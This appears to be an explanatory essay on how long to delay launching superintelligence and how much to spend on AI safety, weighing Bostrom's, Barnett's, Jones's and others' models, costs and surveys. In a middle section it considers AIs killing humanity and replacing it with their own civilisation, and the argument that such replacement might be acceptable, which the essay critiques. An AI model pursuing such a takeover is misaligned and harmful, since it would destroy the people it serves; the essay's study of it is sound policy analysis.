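Binder's 2021 model includes these dangers. People can build superintelligence whenever they like. If it is aligned, humanity fulfils its potential and faces no further danger. If it isn't, humanity dies out. The only goal is to make the good outcome as likely as possible. If b is the yearly risk of extinction from everything else, and p(t) is the catastrophe risk after t years, then the chance of success is

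e^(−b × t) × (1 − p(t))

The first part is the chance that humanity survives until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a safe launch grows each year by a larger percentage than b.

Binder also shows that if b never falls below some positive minimum, humanity should launch eventually, however dangerous the system is, because otherwise something else would kill everyone. This limits how long it makes sense to wait. If a launch today would have an 80% chance of going well and b is 0.1%, waiting more than 223 years can't be right, because by then the other dangers would have had more than a 20% chance of killing everyone.

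If safety improves at a constant rate, this gives a launch-now threshold of b/(b + r), humanity's counterpart to Bostrom's formula. A yearly risk of 0.1% is only an illustration, but it is close to what Toby Ord's estimates imply. Gustafsson and Kosonen report that he puts the total risk this century at about one in six. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, notes that Ord attributes about ten percentage points of that to AI. That leaves about 7% over a century for the other dangers, or 0.07% a year.

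The best waits are as follows if safety improves by 10% a year:

| Whose interests count | Launch-now threshold | Best wait from 5% risk | From 20% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today, constant death rate | 18.6% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| People alive today, rising death rate | 6.2%, rising as they age | None | 8.3 years | 14.8 years |
| Everyone alive at launch | 6.2% | None | 11.1 years | 19.8 years |
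| Humanity as a whole | 0.9% | 15.9 years | 29.0 years | 37.7 years |

If the risk starts at 20%, Bostrom's simple model gives an optimal delay of eight months for people alive today. The same formula applied to humanity as a whole gives a delay of 29 years, with a launch at about 1% risk. About a third of the people alive today would die during those 29 years.

One critic of Bostrom's paper complained that the choice of ethical framework settles the answer in advance. This is largely true when the risk is low. At a 5% risk, launching at once is best for people alive today, but waiting almost 16 years is best for humanity. When the risk is high, the best wait is long under both frameworks, though its length differs.

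The best wait changes greatly with b. Starting from a 20% risk, it is eight years if b is 1% a year and 51 years if b is 0.01%. McAleese cites an estimate of one in 10,000 per century for natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. If those were the only other dangers, the best wait would be about 94 years. This is still far short of ten million years, because a century of 10% yearly progress leaves almost no risk to remove.

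The two views differ more when safety progress is slower. In Bostrom's two-phase model, safety progress eventually falls to 2% a year. If superintelligence were possible now with a 20% risk, he finds that the best pause for people alive today would be 1.3 years, while a planner who cared only about humanity's survival would pause for almost 20. With a 50% risk, the first pause would be 4.1 years and the second 65.

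McAleese roughly estimates that the risk starts at 50% and falls by a steady one percentage point a year, so 50 years of research would solve the problem. A year's delay is worthwhile unless it adds more than about one point of risk from other sources. If that added risk (b) is 0.1% a year, humanity should wait the full 50 years, but people alive today would do best to launch after about 19 years, when the chance of killing everyone would still be 31%.

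Binder was concerned about selfish actors who accept more risk than humanity should and can launch on their own. A new safety technique might make the launch safe enough for them but not for everyone else. Suppose they would launch at any risk below 18.6%, and a new technique cuts the risk from 30% to 15%. They launch at once, at 15%. Without the technique, they would have waited four and a half years and launched at 18.6%, which is worse. The technique backfires only if someone more patient would have taken control during those years. This could happen if a government were about to regulate AI, but that possibility isn't a general reason to keep safety research secret.

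### Giving the future some weight

Many people care most about those who already exist but would still think it terrible if nobody came after them. To represent this, we can take the years that people alive today can expect and add a bonus for humanity's survival. The bonus is measured here against the value of giving everyone alive today 1,400 years. These are the best dates if the risk starts at 20%, b is 0.1%, and death rates rise with age:

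| Value of humanity's survival, compared with 1,400 years for everyone alive today | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 years | 8.3% |
| A tenth as much | 8.9 years | 7.9% |
| The same | 12.6 years | 5.3% |
| Ten times as much | 22.0 years | 2.0% |
| 100 times as much | 27.8 years | 1.1% |
| Nothing else counts | 29.0 years | 0.9% |

Someone who values humanity's survival as much as the long lives of everyone alive today should wait about four years longer than someone who doesn't value it at all.

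However, it's hard to reach the middle of this table just by giving future people less weight, because there could be so many of them. For 8 billion people, 1,400 years each comes to about 11 trillion years, or 140 billion lives of 80 years. Thornley describes a future in which ten billion people live on Earth in each century for the next billion years, which is 10^17 lives, or about 700,000 times as many. Even if each counted for a hundredth as much as someone alive today, the future would still be worth thousands of times more than the present, and the best wait would be 29 years. For the best wait to be 12.6 years, each future life would have to count for only about one 700,000th as much, or humanity's future would have to be far shorter.

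A view that adds up lives in this way can be extremely demanding. Thornley calculates that total utilitarianism would require everyone alive to accept a life barely worth living, if this raised the chance of the long future by eight in ten million. Person-affecting views avoid this, which is one of their main attractions. (Thornley still rejects them, because he thinks similar problems return when one person can split into many.)

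### Can anyone predict the far future?

Barnett has two objections to delaying AI for the sake of the far future. One is that effects over billions of years are too uncertain to guide decisions. Experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do in 20 years, and nobody would support a devastating war because someone calculated that it would do more good than harm over the next billion years. He thinks AI policy should meet the same standard, so anyone who wants a delay has to show that its effects would be predictable and permanent.

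This is a better approach than denying that future people matter. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson argues that rejecting longtermism on moral grounds alone creates severe theoretical problems, possibly worse than those of accepting it, so critics would do better to dispute its factual claims.

The best reply is that the long-term effects of extinction are easier to predict than those of a housing policy. The effects of most decisions get mixed up with everything else that happens, but if everyone dies this century, no one will be alive in the next. Extinction would take the future away from people whatever they would have done with it. We still need to know whether waiting makes extinction less likely, but that is a question about the next few decades.

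Ignoring the far future completely doesn't by itself justify developing AI faster. If the risk starts at 20% and safety improves by 10% a year, people alive today should still wait about eight years. Barnett's case for acceleration also depends on his beliefs that the risk is very low and that delay would barely reduce it. He accepts that a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point.

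Barnett gives an example in which a ten-year pause cuts the risk from superintelligence from 2% to 1%. About 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die during the pause, so people alive today would be worse off. If the risk from other dangers, b, were 0.1% a year, the pause wouldn't help humanity as a whole either, because those dangers would add about as much risk as the pause removed, and the chance of survival would be 98% either way. Barnett took the 2% from someone he was debating, who replied that it was meant as a lower bound and that a pause would probably reduce the risk by more than one percentage point a year.

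Barnett also argues that technologies such as planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. This is a good reason to use weaker AI before stronger AI. It doesn't apply to a launch that could kill everyone, because nobody would survive that failure to learn from it.

David Thorstad raises a different challenge in a paper summarised by Riley Harris. He argues that if humanity faces severe risks, preventing one catastrophe is important but not overwhelmingly so, because another will probably happen before long. If the yearly extinction risk stayed at 0.1% after a successful launch, humanity could expect to last only another 1,000 years. With ten billion people alive at a time, that is 10 trillion years of life, about as much as the 11 trillion that people alive today could gain. Future generations would then be worth roughly as much as the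 present one, and the best wait would be closer to 13 years than to 29. The case for very long delays therefore assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would make humanity safe for a very long time.

### What if AIs take humanity's place?

Barnett also objects that AI differs from an asteroid. A large enough asteroid would leave a dead planet, but AIs that killed everyone would probably build their own civilisation, which might spread through space. If their lives were worth living, a utilitarian who counts all minds equally would consider the loss much smaller than *Astronomical Waste* suggests. The deaths of 8 billion people would still be a disaster, but a utilitarian could weigh them against the billions of lives that AI might save. He thinks the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species, which isn't a utilitarian value.

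How much this matters depends on how valuable an AI civilisation would be. Let v be its expected value as a share of what humanity's future would be worth. The launch-now threshold for the impersonal view becomes

p* = b/((b + r) × (1 − v))

These are the results from a 20% risk, with b at 0.1% and safety improving by 10% a year:

| Expected value of an AI civilisation (v) | Launch-now threshold | Best wait |
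|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 50% | 1.9% | 22 years |
| 90% | 9.4% | 7 years |
| 95.3% or more | 20% or more | None |

If the AIs' future were worth half as much as ours, the best wait would be only seven years shorter. The objection supports haste only if an AI civilisation would be at least nearly as good as a human one.

Nobody knows whether it would be. The AIs might not be conscious, in which case their civilisation could be impressive but contain no well-being. Barnett thinks this is unlikely, because he sees nothing special about biological brains and expects companies to build AIs with complex preferences. One of his critics argued that future people will share our genes and culture, so they are much more likely than AIs to care about what we care about. Barnett replied that AIs will learn from human data and could turn out better or worse than people. But a wide range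 of possibilities doesn't imply an average of 95%, and if many of them involve little or no well-being, the average would be much lower.

The argument also implies something most people would find hard to accept, which is that a utilitarian would welcome AIs that killed everyone and took over if v were above 100%. *Repugnance and replacement* points out that under many moral theories, including many person-affecting ones, it is in principle acceptable to kill people against their will and replace them with much happier beings. Presentism and some necessitarian views are exceptions because they give no weight to the replacements. Barnett cares especially about his family, his friends and other people alive today. That is a good reason to oppose replacement, and it also supports the shorter waits that suit people alive today.

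People can also object to replacement because they want humanity to continue, whoever its future members are. Barnett would call this preference speciesist. None of the models here includes it, because it concerns neither existing people's lifespans nor total well-being.

### A parliament of moral views

Someone who is unsure which of these views is right can choose a date by multiplying the value each view gives to an outcome by the probability that the view is correct. This method almost always favours the view with the biggest numbers. If someone gives total utilitarianism a 1% chance of being right and expects 10^17 future lives, its stakes are still thousands of times larger than those of the person-affecting view, so they should wait about 29 years. The method also assumes that the two views measure value in the same units, which is hard to justify.

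A moral parliament is meant to keep a view from winning just because more would be at stake if it were right. Each view gets delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be right, and the delegates negotiate. Bostrom suggested the person-affecting stance as one caucus but didn't say how many seats it should have. One reader criticized the paper for doing so little to put its conclusions in context alongside the views of other caucuses.

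If the delegates simply voted between two dates, the larger caucus would get exactly what it wanted. Bargaining can do better because the last few points of safety cost people alive today much more than the first few. Here are both sides' interests when the risk starts at 20%:

| Launch after | Life expectancy of people alive today | Chance that humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1,120 years | 80% |
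| 8.3 years | 1,199 years | 91% |
| 12 years | 1,188 years | 93% |
| 19 years | 1,121 years | 95% |
| 29 years | 958 years | 96% |

Delaying the launch from 8.3 years to 12 lowers the life expectancy of people alive today by 1% and raises humanity's chance of survival by about two percentage points. Delaying it from 12 years to 29 adds only three more points and lowers their life expectancy by 19%.

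A standard way to predict a fair bargain is to find the date that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal. If the sides have equal power and no deal means launching at once, the predicted wait is about ten and a half years. If no deal means never launching, the wait is about 12 years. Both dates are much closer to the best date for people alive today than to the best date for humanity, because most of the safety gained by waiting comes in the early years.

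This compromise wouldn't work as well if the risk started at 5%, because people alive today would then be best off launching at once. If failing to agree meant an immediate launch, their delegates would have no reason to accept a delay unless they got something in return. The delegates for future generations could offer to fund longevity research or brain preservation, which would give people alive today a better chance of benefiting from a later launch.

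## Does concern for living people alone justify heavy spending on AI safety?

People can make superintelligence safer by delaying it or by spending more on safety research. Delay leads to deaths, but spending money doesn't have to, so someone who cares only about people alive today can oppose a long pause and still want heavy spending on safety research.

Extra funding for safety research can even shorten the best wait. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and the death rate rises, the best wait is 14.8 years and the risk at launch is 11%. If the funding doubled the speed of that research, so that the risk fell by 19% a year, the best wait would be about 11 years and the risk at launch would be 5%. The average person alive today would then have an 86% chance of living to see a successful launch, up from 77%.

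Whether safety spending also causes delay depends on what it displaces. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that can take computing power for safety either from its customers or from its research on stronger AI. Only taking it from research delays new capabilities. In the baseline simulation, moving customers' computing power into safety, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower. Slowing capability research as well would lower the chance by at most one more percentage point. Customers would still lose some uses of AI, possibly including medical ones.

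### From a 1% risk to $100,000 a person

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts by comparing AI risk with Covid-19. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and the United States gave up about 4% of a year's GDP to limit the deaths. Many experts think that AI is at least as dangerous, so a similar sacrifice might make sense. Jones doesn't rely much on this comparison, since the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount.

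His main argument uses the value of a statistical life, which American regulators put at about $10 million. The figure is based on what people would pay to avoid a small risk of death, not certain death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate such amounts by asking people, or by looking at how much extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs.

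If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. That is more than annual American GDP per person, about $85,000, but the $10 million covers all the years someone has left, while GDP measures one year's income. If the danger comes within the next 20 years, people could spread the payment over that time, at $5,000 a year each, or about 6% of GDP.

This is the most they should pay to remove the whole risk. The right amount to spend depends on how much of the risk the money would remove.

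### Jones's model

In Jones's model, people care only about themselves. They choose what share of their income to spend on safety over ten years, and then face a single risk of extinction. If x is their spending, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ0 + φ × δ0 × e^(−αx)

where δ0 is the risk if they spend nothing, φ is the share that money can remove at all, and α is how well the money works. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% and money can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half, which leaves a risk of 0.75%.

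Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. They should spend 8.3% if the risk before any spending were 0.5%, and 23.2% if it were 2%.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, he also ran 10 million simulations with random ones. The risk varied from 0% to 2%, the removable share from nothing to all of it, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. He then repeated them with some weight on future people, as many as are alive now, and again with a risk of up to 10%:

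| Simulations | Average best spending, share of GDP | Runs where the best spending is zero | Runs where it is at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count | 8.1% | 33% | 65% |
| Future people also count | 18.4% | 15% | 84% |
| Only people alive today count, risk of up to 10% | 20.7% | 13% | 87% |

In the baseline case, counting the future people raises the best spending from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%.

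### The costs are larger than the benefits

These results seem to contain an error. In the baseline case, people spend 15.8% of GDP for ten years, or about $134,000 each. This lowers their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The cost is about four times the benefit, so this level of spending can't be the best choice.

The problem appears to be a mix-up between years and decades. Jones values a life at 180 times what a person consumes in a year, but the equation for the best level of spending needs the value relative to what they consume over the ten-year period. Lives therefore count ten times too much relative to money. The March 2025 draft and Jones's August 2025 slides both have this problem, and neither of the economists whose comments on the paper appear below mentions it.

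Correcting it has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. These are the best amounts to spend each year, with Jones's other baseline inputs unchanged:

| Risk if nobody spends anything | Jones's formula | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | Nothing |
| 2% | 23.2% | Nothing |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 46% | 23.2% |

At a 1% risk, the first dollar returns only about 42 cents in benefits, and spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above 2.4%. By a rough estimate, the best level of spending would be zero in about five out of six of the simulations that count only people alive today, instead of one in three. Counting future people as well would then raise the best level in the baseline case from zero to 4.9% of GDP.

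Concern for living people alone still justifies heavy spending if the risk is high. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At those levels, the corrected model still supports spending 8% to 16% of GDP every year, and the risks of 20% and 50% in Bostrom's examples would justify even more.

The baseline's assumption about what money can do is also very pessimistic, since spending all of America's output for a year removes only a quarter of the risk. A simpler calculation works without the model. An extra $100 billion comes to about $294 per American. If we value a life at $10 million, the spending pays for itself by lowering each American's risk of death by 0.003 percentage points. That means removing 1/340 of the risk if the risk is 1%, or 1/6,800 if it is 20%.

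Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls spending this amount, a third of 1% of GDP, easy to justify. It is much easier to defend than spending 15.8%, but it still requires some reason to think the spending would reduce the risk from AI.

### What would the money buy?

Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, argues that the danger and the remedy are less clear with AI than they were in the pandemic, when people knew what was killing them and what staying at home would cost. Lashkari also doubts that safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI, because most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how companies develop AI. If so, some of the spending would delay AI, and that delay would lead to deaths.

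Jones already accounts for the first point in his model, where the best spending is zero if the money wouldn't work. He also says in the 2026 slides the $100,000 sum is incomplete because it ignores effectiveness. But this doesn't settle how large the effect would be, and he chose the range for it without any data on safety research.

A little evidence suggests that money can buy useful work, at least on problems that researchers can already measure. Chen and colleagues' AI agents were cheap and effective on such problems, so a large budget could go to computing power even if there weren't enough human experts to hire.

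### What governments pay to stop asteroids

In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) questions the $10 million figure because it comes from small risks to individuals, and society may not value preventing extinction at the sum of the values of individual lives. Chevalier instead looks at what the United States pays to prevent a similar danger.

By a generous count, American asteroid defence has cost about $3 billion. Chevalier guesses that it has halved the yearly risk of an asteroid destroying the country or a large part of it, from about 2.4 in a million to 1.2 in a million. Over ten years, this saves about 4,000 American lives on average, so the government paid roughly $0.75 million per life. The comparable figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million, because people would have fewer years left by the time the danger came.

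Low spending doesn't prove that people think extinction matters less. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of Americans thought NASA shouldn't defend against asteroids. Chevalier suggests that the public may struggle to judge very small probabilities, and accepts that Jones could be right about what governments ought to spend. Adding up individual lives is also the natural way to value extinction for someone who counts only people alive today, so the objection is weaker on that view than on the impersonal one.

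Chevalier's other point is that when people stay at home during a pandemic, they mostly protect their own country, but research that prevents an AI catastrophe protects everyone. Other countries may therefore let the United States pay for it, or take more risks themselves. This makes it less likely that any government will spend the right amount, but it doesn't make the research less valuable to people alive today.

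### An ordinary cost-benefit test

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the US government's usual cost-benefit test to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. Using mostly Toby Ord's estimates, they put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 1.85% per decade. This gives the average American about a 1% chance per decade of dying in one, ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

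They propose a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years, and they think it would cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation for the United States goes like this:

- At least five in nine people would die in such a catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
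- At $7 million a life, the low end of the official range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years, the highest official rate, reduces this to $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today. That share is worth $517 billion, so the package passes the cost-benefit test even if only they are counted. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. Using the government's main value of $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate would raise that to more than 20 times.

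The estimate of 0.1 percentage points is a judgment rather than a measurement. The claim is that if we imagine 1,000 worlds that fit what we know about ours, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. The argument depends on this claim, which seems modest.

The package is also of little help in judging AI spending, because at most $10 billion of it goes to AI. Most of the rest goes to pandemic defences, including a network to check waterways and sewage for new germs. On the paper's cautious assumptions, the $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. This supports spending much more than $10 billion only if the extra money also does enough good to justify its cost.

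Shulman and Thornley don't think the same test justifies every precaution. Very cautious regulation could deprive living people of cures and other technologies that would lengthen their lives. Shulman and Thornley consider this a drawback of putting the far future first.

Gregory Lewis made a rougher estimate in 2018, for the whole world and for all extinction risks. The 7.6 billion people then alive had an average of 32.5 years left, so extinction would have deprived them of 247 billion years of life. Lewis assumed a 1% risk over the century, and that spending $1 billion a year would remove a hundredth of that risk. On these assumptions, saving a year of life would cost about $9,200 on average, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. That is worse value than the best global health programmes but better than much of the health spending in rich countries.

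Lewis counted only people's ordinary remaining years of life. If preventing an AI catastrophe gave them Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years instead, each year of life saved would cost about $210. The possibility of much longer lives is the main reason to hurry superintelligence, but it is therefore also a reason to spend more on making it safe.

### How much do people spend now?

The main philanthropic funders gave roughly $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Over half of the 2026 money was to come from one organisation, Coefficient Giving. These totals are partly guesswork, and they count some grants twice. They compare with the recommended sums as follows:

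| | Dollars a year | Compared with expected grants in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected AI safety grants, 2026 | $1.8 billion | – |
| AI's part of Shulman and Thornley's package | $1 billion | About half |
| A third of 1% of American GDP | $100 billion | 55 times |
| 1% of American GDP | $310 billion | 170 times |
| Jones's baseline result, uncorrected | $4.9 trillion | 2,700 times |

Donors alone therefore already spend more on AI safety than Shulman and Thornley asked the government to spend. Jones said in an interview with Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and suggested at least 1% of GDP.

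The grants leave out what AI companies spend on safety themselves. Geoffrey Miller thinks the industry spends $200 billion a year on research, but even if a tenth of that went to safety, it would add only $20 billion. Government programmes are hard to add because many also cover other things. For example, the UK funding described in EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) includes £60 million for a national cyber shield, which may be useful but isn't research on controlling superintelligence.

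A few wealthy donors have put more than $1 billion into work on AI's existential risks over the years, according to a count by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic of the field (Fortune, 2025). Some people think the field already has too much money, but if the United States spent 1% of GDP on AI safety, it would spend that much in a little over a day.

Much of the future funding for AI safety depends on the success of the companies whose products it is meant to make safe. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, links the next wave of grants to two AI companies' stock-market listings, and Anthropic has since listed. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to funding if AI companies lost most of their value, since many donors' wealth is tied to AI. One person Chen consulted thought this might not matter much,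 because safety funding would be less urgent after a crash.

Jones suggests taxing the chips that AI runs on and using the revenue for safety research. The tax would make AI companies pay for some of the danger they impose on everyone else. It would also make AI more expensive to develop, which would probably slow development a little.

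## Is a longer expected life what people want, and who may take the risk for them?

Suppose the models are right that a certain launch date would give people alive today the longest lives on average. Many of them might still not want that date, because they care about more than how long and how comfortably they live. And people who would accept the risk for themselves may have no right to impose it on everyone else.

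### What the models leave out

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Bostrom's forum post that counting quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) misses much of what ordinary people want. They want their children to have happy lives, they don't want the world to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Living people have these wishes, so the objection applies even if we give future generations no weight for their own sake.

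Habryka is confident that practically all politicians would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. In Bostrom's models this would not count as a loss, because nobody alive would die any sooner.

Habryka also compared the paper's stance to that of a sociopath who would kill anyone to stay alive. Another reader thought this unfair, since many people hold person-affecting views out of concern for others. But that reader agreed with Kulveit that it's odd to count living people's welfare and ignore their goals. If a living person badly wants humanity to survive, a person-affecting view can count humanity's survival as good for that person. In the earlier example with a 20% risk, people who valued humanity's survival as much as long lives for everyone alive today would wait 12.6 years instead of 8.3.

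Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He thought the wish for the world not to end belonged in the impersonal analysis that he had put off. This is unconvincing, because the people who have this wish are the same living people whose interests the paper is meant to measure. He also suggested that AI could help people understand the world by explaining it better or by improving their minds, and noted that people already don't understand most of the technology they use.

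That may satisfy people who want explanations, but others may want the world to stay familiar. One reader pointed out that many people, religious or not, distrust attempts to defeat death. They might be repelled by a world remade by superintelligence, even if nothing went wrong.

A defender of the models could say that such people are confused and would want the longer life if they thought clearly. Häggström calls this paternalism. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he rejects the kind that offers people very long lives at a 95% risk of killing everyone. Bostrom lists several reasons why people's stated preferences may differ from their interests. For example, they may misjudge the risk or give an answer because it sounds respectable. His list also includes caring about a grandchild or future generations, which isn't a mistake.

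### Do people act as if the future mattered?

Barnett doubts that most people care strongly about humanity's long-term future. Birth rates are falling worldwide, people and governments save little, and the American government has large debts. People usually choose cheap fuel over climate policy, and nearly all political debate is about people alive now. He accepts that most people have some concern for the future, but thinks it would have to be very strong to outweigh their interest in avoiding Alzheimer's disease or keeping their parents alive. If he is right, counting people's wishes gives much the same answer as counting their welfare.

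Habryka replied that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. He thinks that when they neglect the future, they do so because they can't predict it, and that this excuse doesn't apply to extinction. Bostrom answered that governments spend far less on such plans than on services for the present population. He added that, given public debt, they may take more from future generations than they give them.

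Most of this evidence doesn't measure the wish that Kulveit and Habryka describe. A couple who stop at one child may care a great deal about the world that child will live in, and people may borrow from their grandchildren because they expect the grandchildren to be richer.

In another online debate, one participant used the same method against Barnett, arguing that people invest even less in fighting ageing than in preventing catastrophes, so by his reasoning they don't mind dying of old age. Barnett replied that much ordinary medicine slows ageing without being described that way, as do anti-smoking campaigns, and that people would pay a lot for an anti-ageing treatment that worked. The participant partly accepted this. But Barnett's opponents could equally say that people would pay a lot to prevent extinction if they saw a clear danger and a clear remedy.

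In that debate, people also guessed how much extinction risk society would accept to avoid a year's delay. Barnett thought the common-sense answer was closer to 1% than to 0.1%, another participant preferred 0.1%, and a guess for governments was 0.01%. These are the waits that each figure implies if the risk falls by 10% a year:

| Risk worth accepting to avoid a year's delay | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
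|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 7 years | 15 years |
| 0.1% | 1% | 28 years | 37 years |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 50 years | 59 years |

Nobody in the debate had asked the public. The guesses differ by a factor of 100, and that difference changes the date more than almost any assumption in Bostrom's tables.

### How long do people want to live?

Pew Research Center's *On average, Americans want to live until they're 91* (2025) reports a survey that asked 8,750 American adults in September 2025, "If you had a choice, until what age would you want to live?" The average answer was 91, and 29% wanted to reach at least 100. Only 7% chose 120 or more, although the answer box accepted numbers up to 200 (Pew Research Center, 2025, detailed results).

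If we take the average literally, a 40-year-old American wants to live about 51 more years and can expect to live about 40. If a successful launch were worth only those 51 years and the risk started at 50%, the best wait would be about 24 years, as with the 50-year limit considered earlier.

But the question didn't promise good health, so many people probably pictured old age as it is now. YouGov asked Britons in 2018 how long they would want to live if they were sure of staying healthy. Even then, 40% didn't want to pass 100, while 17% wanted to live forever. Older people were the least interested:

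| Age | Want to reach 200 or more, but not live forever | Want to live forever |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 13% | 17% |
| 25–34 | 15% | 23% |
| 65 and over | 5% | 10% |

This is a difficulty for the argument that the old have the most reason to hurry. Bostrom thinks people turn down extra years largely because they associate them with illness and loneliness. Most of these people still declined when YouGov promised them good health, although it didn't promise that their friends would live on too.

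The answers also depend heavily on the wording. In YouGov's *Will it be possible to live forever?*, when Britons could imagine keeping their minds and staying at their preferred bodily age, 41% wanted to live forever and 42% didn't. In a global survey from the Oxford Longevity Project, 37.4% wanted to live forever and the same share didn't. The share who did was 54.9% in India and 16.4% in Japan, so surveys of rich countries may understate how many people worldwide want to live forever.

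People may also be shy about admitting they want a very long life. In Pew Research Center's 2013 report *Living to 120 and Beyond*, most Americans said they wouldn't want treatments that let them live to 120 or more, but about two-thirds thought most other people would.

The most recent survey also found mixed views. In *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, McKeever (2026) reports that 61% of 1,000 American adults would stop their biological age at a chosen year if they could. But only 9% saw ageing as a medical condition that science should actively try to treat, and nearly a fifth wouldn't give up anything for extra years. After hearing about the possible dangers of new longevity treatments, 48% wanted trials to go ahead only with extreme caution, and 13% wanted them to go ahead rapidly.

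People who don't want to live for centuries could refuse the treatments, but they would still face the same chance of death from the launch as everyone else, with much less to gain.

### How much risk would they accept from AI?

Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, asked 933 Australians about trade-offs similar to Bostrom's. Four in five would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half wouldn't accept even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, whereas in Bostrom's now-or-never model a 33% risk is acceptable for the extra 20 years alone.

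We can use the timing model, with a death rate that rises as people age, to evaluate the ten-year delay that 80% of Australians would support. If a successful launch gives people 1,400 years, launching now at a 5% risk gives them 1,330 years on average, while launching in ten years at a 0.5% risk gives them about 1,280. The delay therefore lowers life expectancy by about 50 years. But if success gives them only 60 years, the delay raises life expectancy from 57 years to about 64. So even by Bostrom's method, supporting the delay is sensible for people who expect AI to bring useful medicine but not the end of ageing.

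A 50-year delay is harder to explain in this way, because about two-thirds of the people alive today would die during it. Noetel uses the results to argue for regulation, but doesn't say whether the survey reminded people of these deaths. He reports that only 23% trust technology companies to make AI safe, so some may have doubted that they would see the promised benefits. He gives no results by age, so we can't tell whether older Australians would accept more risk, as the models suggest they should.

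Other surveys also find that people want AI to go slower. *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* (Calabrese, 2026) describes a January 2026 survey by a campaign group, the Safe AI Campaign, in which almost two-thirds of Australians thought AI was moving too fast. The group's report, *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), adds that 46% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. In earlier American polls, 51% to 61% supported a pause in AI research and 19% to 25% opposed it.

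These views may not be very strong. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. In it, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Barnett could take this as further evidence that people care little about extinction. Other possible explanations are that voters think their vote won't change anything, or that they gave the pollster an answer they don't quite believe.

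### Asking the patient

Kulveit also objected to the surgery analogy, because in real surgery the patient decides, while in Bostrom's analysis a planner works out the best time to operate and the patient's preferences play no part. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably does make the final decision, and that someone can still work out the trade-offs to help them choose. He also thinks the process that sets the date of superintelligence is unlikely to be fully legitimate, so people may mainly want to know whether to push for an earlier or later date.

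This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone permission to act on the result. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however good the odds. Parents can usually consent for a small child, and a surgeon may go ahead without consent if the patient is unconscious and would die before anyone could ask. This emergency exception fits superintelligence badly because billions of adults are able to answer.

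Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, begins with a taxi that reaches a drawbridge just as the bridge starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström compares this to OpenAI's then-imminent release of GPT-5. He accepts that GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes. But he objects that a disaster would also kill far more people, and that OpenAI, unlike the taxi driver, doesn't ask the people it puts at risk.

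The decision in the example is easy because the passengers have almost nothing to gain. If one of them were having a heart attack, and arriving five minutes sooner would raise that person's chance of survival by ten percentage points, the jump would save lives on average. The driver should still ask the others, since they would be risking their lives for someone else, and some of them might say yes.

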